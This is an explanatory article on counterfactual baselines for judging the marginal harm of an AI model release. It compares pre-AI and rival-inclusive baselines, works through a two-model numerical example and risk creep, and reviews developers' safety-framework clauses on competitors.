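# Counterfactual baselines for the marginal harm of a single AI release

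## What marginal harm is and what it is measured against

In AI risk assessment, a counterfactual baseline is the imagined world that an assessor compares with a world containing a new AI model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models make such comparisons before a release, because whether to release a model, and on what terms, seems to depend on what it would change. A model that explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen changes a lot if nobody could get such an explanation before, but much less if a rival's model already gives the same explanation to anyone who asks. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the rival's model belongs in the comparison, partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

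### The terms

Absolute risk is the whole expected harm from a model, or from all models, with no rival's contribution subtracted. "Expected" has its statistical sense: weight each possible harm by its probability and add up. Marginal risk is a difference between two such totals:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the baseline world*

Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with the release minus the harm that would occur in a comparison world, called the baseline. "Marginal" means additional rather than small, as in an economist's marginal cost, so a marginal risk can be enormous.

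Marginal harm is the same difference, measured in harm that occurs rather than harm that an assessor expects. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. The marginal risk is five expected deaths a year. The marginal harm in any given year will almost certainly be zero, but it could be 1,000 deaths. Even after an attack, it would be hard to tell whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model.

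An assessor who leaves rivals' models out of the baseline also has to leave them out of the world with the release. Otherwise she compares today's world, which has every developer's models, to a world with none, and attributes the whole difference in harm to one developer.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, gives the usual reason for estimating a difference in risk rather than an absolute level. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little data on them, so any absolute figure is hard to defend, but one can often compare two situations without knowing the exact probability in either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar difficulty in more everyday settings. An organisation that replaces an existing process with an AI system often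 cannot score either one against the right answers, because outcomes arrive late or never become known, so the paper proposes estimating the difference between the two directly. This works to the extent that the same unknowns affect both situations. It helps less when the unknown is the comparison situation itself, such as what a would-be attacker would have done with another company's product.

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated alternative such as a search engine. Experimenters can hope to measure it in trials with volunteers, but it is only one part of marginal risk. If 100 people a year attempt a harmful task and a model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, the uplift is two percentage points and two more people succeed each year. If nobody attempts the task, the uplift is the same but the marginal risk is zero.

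Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, using filters that catch misuse, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an association whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report that year, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes these policies as if-then structures with two thresholds. The first is whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer examines it more closely and adds safeguards. The second is whether the model, with its safeguards, is fit to deploy or train further. The baseline matters most at the second threshold, where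 the developer must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and compared with what. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues counted at least six whose frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its release cannot be undone. The developer can stop handing out new copies, but people who already have one can share it and retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. A company that serves its model only through its own website or programming interface can still cut off a user or withdraw the product. Every baseline set after an open-weight model's release should therefore include that model among what people can already get, but should include a closed model only while its owner still offers it.

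### Which world to compare with

An assessor has at least six comparison worlds to choose from.

- A world without modern AI. The would-be attacker has textbooks, search engines and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. Testers sometimes use a human baseline instead, and set the model's performance on a task beside that of people.
- The world at a past date, usually 2023. The date stays put while technology moves on, so a model from 2026 and a model from 2030 face the same yardstick.
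- The developer's own last model. This is convenient, since the developer has both models in the building. It also moves with every release. A company that ships four versions, each adding 1.5 units of expected harm to the one before, ends up 6 units above its starting point without ever having reported more than 1.5.
- What rivals offer on release day. The developer now needs to know what other companies' models can do and how well their safeguards hold, mostly from the outside.
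- What rivals will probably release soon. This baseline is a forecast, and it covers the common situation in which a developer is a few months ahead of the field and expects company.
- A world in which every developer follows the same rule. Here the thing under assessment changes. The assessor no longer looks at one release with everyone else's behaviour held still. She compares what happens if all developers act on one policy ("release once a competitor has something similar", say) with what happens if all of them act on another.

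A fixed baseline excludes modern AI or is frozen at a past date; some writers call it a pre-AI baseline. A rival-inclusive baseline, or post-AI baseline, includes the models other developers have released or soon will. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, is the source of the pre-AI and post-AI labels. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. This is a serious gap in a published risk assessment, because "This model adds little risk" can mean that it adds little to what people could do in 2023, or that it adds little to what they can do with the most dangerous product now on the market. A reader who doesn't know which baseline was used learns very little from the claim.

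Usage also varies on whether a comparison with a fixed past baseline counts as marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum reserves "marginal risk assessment" for comparisons with the current ecosystem and calls a fixed baseline a "static historical standard". But a comparison with 2023 also measures a difference between two worlds, so it seems clearer to treat both as marginal risk with different baselines. The Forum left the choice between them open. A developer that keeps a fixed baseline may be at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. With a moving baseline, many small increases in risk can each be judged acceptable and still add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

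### Where the idea came from

Safety engineers used versions of this comparison long before chatbots existed. European transport regulators call one GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). It requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. According to STRMTG, the French government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, France put the principle into a decree on urban guided transport, such as metros and trams, in May 2003. The legal wording is "at least equivalent", so the principle is also known as GAME. The principle is still in force under a successor decree of 2017, which requires the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties to be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems.

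The regulators restrict which comparisons an applicant may use. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide for operators and builders, lets an applicant argue from an existing system only where no recognised technical standards apply. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident revealing a safety defect, and the applicant must account for any improvement in good practice since it was built. The guide explicitly rules out putting a new system into service on the grounds that it is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one. An applicant also may not offset worse safety in collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as trains hitting pedestrians.

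A new tram line draws people out of their cars, which may well save lives, but the applicant may not count those savings in the safety case. STRMTG says that allowing this would inevitably reduce the safety of future transport systems. An AI developer might make the same kind of argument by saying that its users would otherwise be using a rival's less carefully made product.

STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the GAME principle to driverless road transport. It quotes the transport code as allowing a dedicated safety study instead when no comparable system exists.

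GAMAB is related to marginal risk, but it compares the safety level of a new system with that of an old one, while marginal risk concerns how much the new system adds to total harm. A tenth tram line that is as safe as the other nine meets the GAMAB standard, even though it adds accidents to the city's total. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB as a precedent, but they also point out that measuring risk against competitors would look odd in other fields. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. The nearest parallel they find is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several others already hold may count as a small added risk, but those laboratories operate under strict outside oversight.

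In AI, the idea took shape in an argument over open models. By early 2024 governments in the United States and Europe were deciding how to treat models with downloadable weights, and researchers had published alarming demonstrations of what such models could be made to produce. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that many of these demonstrations lacked a comparison. A language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, they noted, but so can the internet. They wanted analysts to estimate what open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, and they proposed six steps for doing it. One of their own two worked cases, digitally altered sexual images of people who never consented, shows how the steps run:

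1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Here it is individuals and online groups, making images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals among them.
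4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Users can tune them to depict a specific person, after which people with no expertise can turn out images, and there were several documented incidents.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. The models run on a phone, so recalling them is hopeless, though going after versions built for this purpose is feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Whatever safeguards future models have, people will go on misusing the ones already out.

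Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here. They judged the marginal risk low in their other case, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They were judging the models of February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. They also reviewed seven earlier misuse studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk to society, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that this did not make them wrong.

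The framework leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst. The default is the status quo, but the paper allows others, including hypothetical ones such as the same model offered only through the developer's own interface. Among the limitations listed in the paper, the framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits, covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and does not coordinate the parties whose decisions interact. The lack of coordination matters more once several developers have similar models and are watching one another.

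### Two models, A and B

An invented example shows how much marginal harm can depend on the baseline. Two developers have similar models, A and B. Expected yearly harm, in arbitrary units, is 10 if neither model is released, 16 if only one is, and 18 if both are. The total with both is 18 rather than 22 because people could do much of the same harm with either model.

How much does A add? If B is absent, 16 − 10 = 6. If B is present, 18 − 16 = 2. Model A has the same abilities, the same safeguards and the same customers in both calculations. Now suppose its developer's policy calls for expensive safeguards whenever a release adds more than 3. With a fixed baseline it has to build them, and with a rival-inclusive baseline it does not. B's developer can run the same calculation with the names swapped. If each takes the other's release for granted, each finds a 2 and goes ahead, and the world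 ends up at 18, which is 8 above where it started. (Neither 6 + 6 nor 2 + 2 makes 8, so dividing the joint harm between the two developers takes some further rule.)

Releases rarely fall on the same day, so suppose B comes out six months after A. With A, the yearly rate is 16 for the first six months and 18 for the next six, which gives a first-year total of 8 + 9 = 17. Without A, the rate is 10 and then 16, which gives 5 + 8 = 13. A therefore adds 4 in the first year and 2 in each later year. In general, if B comes out a fraction *g* of a year after A, A adds 6*g* + 2(1 − *g*), or 2 + 4*g*, in the first year.

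| Comparison | Harm in the baseline world | Harm with the release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B absent | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| A, with B present | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| A, with B six months behind (first year) | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| A and B together, against neither | 10 | 18 | 8 |

The timing case separates two baselines that are easy to confuse. B is not yet available when A comes out, so A's developer still gets 6 if it counts only what rivals offer that day. It gets 4 only if it counts what it expects B's developer to do. When B comes out half a year later, A is already on the market, so B's developer reports 2. Comparing that 2 with A's release-day 6 makes B look three times safer, although the two models are equally dangerous.

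A forecast can also be wrong. If A's developer thinks B will be released alongside A with probability *p*, and otherwise will not be released at all, then A's marginal risk is 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 6 − 4*p*. When *p* is 75%, the marginal risk is 3. This formula holds only if B's plans do not depend on whether A is released, which is a large assumption about competitors who watch each other closely.

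A model's marginal harm can also change after its release. Suppose A is open-weight and B is closed, and A's developer released A because it would add only 2. A year later, B's owner withdraws B. A now adds 6, and its developer cannot take it back.

### Three positions, four questions

One position excludes rival AI from the baseline, so model A's developer is responsible for the 6 units of harm A adds to a fixed baseline, whatever model B's developer does. Another includes what rivals have released, because once B is out, withholding A or making it safer can prevent at most 2 units. The third is joint assessment, in which someone first judges the combined 8 units and only then considers what that implies for A or B.

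They disagree on four questions. Is A's developer excused if much of the same harm would have happened through B anyway? The 2 in the example is made up, so how much does one more release add in practice when similar models exist? Does releasing A change when B comes out, or how well B's developer protects it? And what makes a safeguard on A, or a government restriction on it, proportionate to the burden it imposes while B remains available without the same limits?

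## The case for leaving rival AI models out of the baseline

In the two-model example, model B's release cuts the harm attributed to model A from 6 to 2. A has not changed and the world has become more dangerous, yet A's developer can now describe its model as a small addition to the problem. People who favour a fixed baseline think a safety standard should require A's developer to keep reporting 6, whatever B's developer does.

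### Anthropic's exclusion rule

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took this view in one of the first safety frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, belonged at level 2. A level 3 model would need much better protection against theft, and Anthropic would not deploy it until thorough adversarial testing had found no risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, or if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. Anthropic measured that increase against the existing risk from sources like search engines and textbooks.

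According to a footnote, the comparison could change over time, and a model's level could fall from 3 to 2 if biological or cyber defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But a developer could not count increased availability that came from other companies' language models. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that a catastrophic risk from other models does not make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

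Anthropic's two reasons are separate. The first, the race to the bottom, is a prediction about incentives. If each company may point to the others, standards fall everywhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the same worry about models that competitors have not released yet. If companies' risk estimates allow for what their rivals will probably do, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The second reason concerns responsibility, and it would hold even if no company changed its behaviour in response to another.

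The exclusion also closes a gap in the policy's definitions. Anthropic defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. Suppose an attacker uses Claude to build a weapon when a rival's model would have served just as well. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover the resulting devastation, because it would have occurred without Claude. Limiting the baseline to search engines and textbooks means the definition does cover it.

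According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 policy made an exception to this rule for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if, for instance, a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The exception was much narrower than a general permission to match whatever a competitor does.

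Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since then, and later versions let competitors' conduct affect its plans. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, still uses the fixed comparison, but more narrowly, in one of its four capability thresholds. That threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

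So Anthropic's model crosses the threshold once it can replace the specialist, even if a rival's model already can. The baseline has changed slightly since the first version, which excluded all language models, whereas the 2026 footnote includes those available in 2023. The change probably makes little difference, because Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to present significant risks of catastrophe.

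The threshold for automated research uses a related comparison, though it measures speed rather than harm. Anthropic will consider it crossed if, among other things, AI progress reaches double the fastest sustained rate observed without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. This baseline also comes from a period before the technology being assessed could affect it, and the reason for fixing it is similar. If Anthropic compared each year with the year before, a steady acceleration might never look dramatic.

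After a model crosses a threshold, its developer still has to decide which safeguards to require. Describing an earlier version of the policy in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess how dangerous a model was before safeguards, and could take competitors into account when deciding how much protection to require. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic will also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total risk looks limited beside that of other developers' models.

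### Two baselines in one sentence

Other developers are less clear about their comparison. Under its framework, Amazon considers whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search. A rival's chatbot is an existing tool, but Williams and colleagues say only that the phrase might include other models. Microsoft's framework has similar wording but expressly includes currently available open-weight models.

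Jide Alaga and Michael Chen reported this inconsistency in their workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Their post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so a single careless release can change the standard for every developer that uses that baseline. The Frontier Model Forum likewise noted that risky releases by irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for all the others.

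Alaga and Chen recommended that developers:

- say whether they are using a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline;
- be more open about the factors that contribute to risk;
- prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

None of these requires a developer to adopt a fixed baseline. A developer could follow the first and third while comparing itself with rivals, as long as it said so and somebody kept track of the total.

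*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the use of such baselines with older practice. Safety managers traditionally describe a risk by how severe and how likely the harm is, distinguish the risk before protective measures from the risk that remains afterwards, and use explicit methods to decide how much is tolerable. Many AI developers instead report how much the risk differs from a baseline they choose. Citing Alaga and Chen, the paper warns that if that baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

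Some outside reviewers already treat comparison with rivals as a defect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score on defining its risk tolerance because the framework let the company justify deployment based on the increase in risk relative to competitors. But every developer in the assessment scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

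### How small increases accumulate

Writers on this subject often call the problem the "boiling frog", after the story of a frog that stays in a pan because the water warms too slowly for it to notice. The arithmetic is the same as for compound interest. Set the starting risk at 1.00, and let any developer release a model that adds no more than 5% to the risk at the time. Four developers each release four models, and every release uses its full allowance. The total is then

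*1.05 × 1.05 × … × 1.05 (sixteen times) = 1.05¹⁶ ≈ 2.18*

Risk has more than doubled, even though every release passed. The standard has also become looser without anyone rewriting it. The first developer could add 0.05, but by the sixteenth release 5% of the current risk is about 0.10, so the last developer could add twice as much.

Overlap between similar models does not lower this total, because each 5% is already what a release adds with all the earlier models present. The calculation can overstate the total only if developers leave part of their allowance unused.

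A fixed baseline stops the compounding, but the limit on total risk depends on whether developers share the 5% allowance. If it covers everyone's models together, the total can never exceed 1.05. If each developer has its own 5% and leaves its rivals' models out of both worlds in the comparison, four developers could bring the total to 1.20 when their contributions simply add up. The total would be lower if those contributions overlap, and could be higher if attackers can do more with two developers' models together than with either alone.

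| Releases so far | Each may add 5% of current risk | Each may add 0.05 | Four developers, each with 5% over the fixed baseline | One shared 5% over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 4.76 | 2.60 | 1.20 | 1.05 |

After one release each, a separate allowance for every developer gives nearly the same total as the moving baseline. The totals diverge with further releases, because a developer with a fixed allowance has to fit all the models it currently offers inside the same 5%. Each new developer still adds an allowance, so ten developers could bring the total to 1.50. The shared limit of 1.05 avoids this, but the first company to release could use all of it unless somebody divides it up, which is already a form of joint assessment.

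The second column of totals shows that the example does not depend on percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating an increase as an amount, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A limit of 0.05 per release slows the growth, but the total still has no ceiling because the count starts again with each release.

In its discussion of open-weight models, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts that attention to marginal risk helps keep interventions proportionate. But it also warns that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk indefinitely" could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, even if each model is only slightly riskier than what came before. The Frontier Model Forum calls this process "risk creep". The report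 asks for some standard against which to judge the increments, and either a fixed baseline or a limit on absolute risk could serve.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, states the case most sharply. It grants that comparing a new language model with existing ones, rather than with the web, could be valuable for assessing the marginal risk of a particular release, but warns that as the number of models grows, this baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". As the table shows, growth is exponential if each release is allowed to add a share of current risk, or if the number of releases itself grows exponentially. If each release may add only a constant amount and models arrive at a steady rate, risk grows linearly, which is slower but eventually just as unacceptable.

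The Berkeley recommendations are strictest about open-weight models, and reject any policy that makes a release depend on how the model compares with the developer's previous open-weight release. Extra care is justified because a developer cannot take back its open-weight models if it finds that it has allowed risk to increase gradually.

Weak tests make the problem worse. Suppose a developer's tests cannot reliably detect an increase in risk smaller than 10%, and each of its models is 5% riskier than the last. If it compares each model only with its predecessor, it will find no measurable increase every time, even if it reports its results honestly. If it uses a fixed baseline, the small increases add up, and the tests can detect the difference by the second model, which is 10.25% riskier than the baseline. This seems a stronger practical argument than the compounding itself because it doesn't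 depend on anyone adopting a 5% rule, only on tests missing small changes, as current tests of dangerous capabilities surely do.

### Measuring from a fixed baseline

Estimating risk without AI has one practical advantage, which is that it can use historical records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method in which modellers describe a scenario, such as a cyberattack, as a series of quantities and estimate each one for a world in which nobody uses language models. They rely on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews each scenario before they add language models to it. A baseline that includes rival models has no such history. The competing model may be a few weeks old, and any harm it has helped to cause may not have come to light.

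The developer also needs less information about other companies. Determining what its own model can do is already hard. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it was still determining whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. A developer that compares itself with rivals has to answer the same question about their models too.

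Some dangers did not exist before AI. The quantitative modellers say that their comparison applies somewhat differently to loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human direction, because such scenarios have no equivalent without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly distinguishes risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks it creates. For risks that AI creates, the fixed baseline is zero, so marginal risk equals absolute risk. A rule that allows "5% more than before AI" makes no sense for these risks because 5% of zero is zero, so someone has to decide directly how large a chance of losing control is tolerable.

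### Objections and replies

Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline year, but the choice of year matters less than the limit on harm. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 10.5 units of harm. If the harm was 10 units in 2023 and 7.5 in some earlier year, she can describe the same limit as 5% above 2023 or 40% above the earlier year. Choosing a later year is a problem only if she keeps the percentage the same, because the baseline then includes any harm added in between. The baseline year should therefore come before models were dangerous, and 2023 qualifies if Anthropic was right that Claude 2 and its contemporaries were not.

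A harder version of the objection is that a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the technology of 2023, gets more difficult to measure each year. Testers who want to measure uplift against a search engine need volunteers who have not learned the subject from a chatbot, and a search engine whose results contain no AI-written answers. By 2030 both may be hard to find. Historical records help testers estimate how often attacks happened, but they are less useful for judging what a particular group of people would have managed with old tools. Developers could preserve some of the evidence by keeping old models and old test results, but they can't preserve a supply of volunteers who haven't learned from chatbots.

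The Frontier Model Forum objects that a standard permanently fixed in 2023 ignores how threats change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. A vaccine may make a pathogen less dangerous, or a new laboratory technique may make it easier to produce. A developer that ignored the vaccine would keep expensive safeguards against a diminished threat.

Anthropic already gave a reply in a 2023 footnote, which was to adjust the baseline for better defences but not for what other companies' models make available. Suppose better biological defences halve every figure in the two-model example, so that expected harm is 5 with neither model and 8 with A alone. A now adds 3 instead of 6, and a policy that requires expensive safeguards above 3 no longer requires them. The developer may relax its safeguards because its model has become less harmful. Under a baseline that includes rival models, A's figure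 also falls when B comes out, but A is as useful to an attacker as before, and the attacker has only gained a second option.

This distinction is attractive but does not quite match the rule, because Anthropic also allowed a model's level to fall if dangerous information became more widely available. Like model B, a textbook that publishes the steps for making a weapon gives the attacker a second option without making A less useful. It is hard to justify counting the textbook but not model B on grounds of responsibility, since the developer of A wrote neither. Incentives provide a better justification, because an AI company's competitors might loosen their standards in response to the company loosening its own, while textbook authors do not. AI developers also make up the industry whose total risk the standard is meant to limit, so a rule that treats their products as background exempts the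 risk it is supposed to control.

Even so, the line would be hard to apply. If someone posts instructions from a chatbot on a public forum, the developer would have to trace where the text came from to decide whether it counts as information that has become more available or as the effect of another company's language model. Improved defences raise a similar question when rivals' AI helped to build them, but the footnote excludes only the spread of information. A developer could therefore count a rival's contribution to defence in its own favour while ignoring the rival's contribution to attack. This asymmetry favours removing safeguards, and someone who wanted a cautious baseline might well drop it.

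The most serious objection is that a fixed baseline does not show how much harm withholding a model would prevent. Once B is out, withholding A prevents 2 units of harm, but the fixed baseline still gives a figure of 6. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) starts from this concern. It recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, on the ground that a model adds very little if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. Even then, a comparison on release day is not enough. The framework points to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as showing that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible when a model's protections are easy to get around, and that users can weaken those protections further by modifying the model later.

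Defenders of the fixed baseline can admit that 6 is the wrong forecast and still want it as the standard. If both developers use 2, neither has to add safeguards, and total harm rises from 10 to 18. If both use 6, both have to add safeguards. If those safeguards remove three quarters of the additional harm, the total rises only to 12. Neither developer could achieve this alone, and neither would find a reason to try if it calculated only what its own restraint would change while the other carried on.

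That reply assumes that both developers follow the rule. If only A's developer does, it pays for the safeguards and prevents at most 2 units, while customers who dislike the restrictions can go to B. Anthropic cited this difficulty in 2026 to explain why it changed its policy. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now thinks that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies could set the pace and make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

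The objection counts against using a fixed baseline as the only guide to what one company should do when others will not cooperate. It is much weaker against using one to decide whether a model is dangerous and to tell the public so. A developer can report that its model adds 6 to the world of 2023, and then argue separately that withholding it would prevent only 2. Readers can accept the first claim and still dispute the second, which depends on how B's safeguards work and who would switch to it.

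## The case for counting what rivals have already released

Once model B is on the market, withholding model A prevents only 2 units of harm a year, even if A's developer reports 6. People who want rivals' models in the baseline think the decision about A should depend on the 2, because they care about how much risk the world faces and that is how much the developer's decision changes it.

The argument works best for deliberate misuse. An attacker whom A refuses can ask B, so a filter on A may delay him by no more than a few minutes. Suppose A's developer can build safeguards that remove three quarters of the harm its release adds. If B doesn't exist, the safeguards prevent 4.5 units a year. If an unprotected B is already on sale, they prevent 1.5. They cost the same and block the same harmless questions about viruses either way, so preventing each unit of harm costs three times as much when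 B exists. Williams and colleagues criticize companies that compare themselves with competitors, but they find this part of the reasoning intuitive. A company may well ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

A second argument is that a careful developer that paused while others went ahead would also lose its ability to do safety research, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns. Suppose A's developer lowers the harm from everyone else's models by 3 units by staying at the front of the field, perhaps because it invents safeguards that others copy. Withholding A would then prevent 2 units of harm but lose that 3-unit reduction, for a net increase in harm of 1 unit.

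The argument about filters lets a developer drop only a redundant filter, but this one permits much more. A developer that estimated the benefit of its staying in business at 7 units could release A even if B did not exist, because A adds only 6 units of harm. Nobody has measured that benefit, and the company estimating it would gain from a high estimate.

Williams and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive, although none of the companies states one in its safety framework. Safeguards take money and time, and a company that only matches its competitors' safeguards saves both when those competitors are careless. They add that safeguards also have commercial value because they attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation, and protect its reputation if something goes wrong. Keeping a safeguard that rivals have dropped may therefore cost less than it seems.

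### What the companies' clauses allow

The table shows what each of the six developers that Williams and colleagues list compared itself with in October 2025.

| Framework | What counts in the comparison | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
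| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Anything that would let the harm occur without Meta's model | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Other tools and information, including current open-weight models | The estimate of what the model adds |
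| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, which might include rival models | The estimate of what the model adds |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to adjusting its safeguards in response to a competitor. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors, and the second added a section on marginal risk. OpenAI said that before adjusting its safeguards, it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed and conclude that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information supporting that claim.

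Staying more protective than a careless rival is easy. If B's filters stop 20% of misuse attempts, A's developer could let its own rate fall from 90% to 21% and still keep the promise. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but how much more depends on what "meaningfully" means. With an unprotected B on the market, harm is 16. Releasing A brings the total to 16.5 if its safeguards remove three quarters of its added harm, and to 17.5 if they remove only one quarter. Weakening the safeguards in this way raises total harm by about 6%, and the harm added by the two models by about 15%. OpenAI would need to say which figure it cares about and how large a rise it would accept.

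A company can't easily confirm from the outside what a rival has done. If it relies on the rival's technical papers and press releases, it may use test results that aren't comparable with its own, or believe an exaggeration. If it overestimates what the rival's model can do or underestimates the model's safeguards, it will weaken its own safeguards for no good reason. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and testers who see only a model's answers can miss others. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks don't explain how companies would deal with these problems, though companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help.

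A company can be wrong about its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A developer that takes eleven months to correct a fault in its own filters is poorly placed to certify that a rival's are weaker.

Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in 2025. In February the company said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that sentence but kept the option of lowering security when its model is not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security. This makes some sense for security, because a thief gains little by stealing weights if he can download equally good ones. But "publicly available" could also describe a closed model that people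 use through a website, which is a poor substitute for stolen weights because the thief can't retrain it to stop refusing his requests.

Meta instead sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose an attacker could carry out the scenario with either model A or model B. Removing one model would not stop him, because he could use the other. Neither model is therefore critical on this test, although he needs one of them.

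OpenAI's clause would at least leave A classified as dangerous, and OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards. Under Meta's test, A never reaches the threshold, so Meta may have nothing to announce. How bad this is depends on how Meta applies the test, which Williams and colleagues found unclear.

### Which rival models count

The clauses differ on whether a rival's model must already exist. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses cover models that are already out, which an assessor can at least try to test. Anthropic's 2025 clause also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. A stricter rule would count only open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

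Even a model that is on sale today may not be there for long. Suppose B is closed, and each year there is a 20% chance that its owner withdraws it or secures it properly. After *t* years the chance that B is still available without protection is 0.8ᵗ, so the expected harm that A adds in a year is

*2 × 0.8ᵗ + 6 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) = 6 − 4 × 0.8ᵗ*

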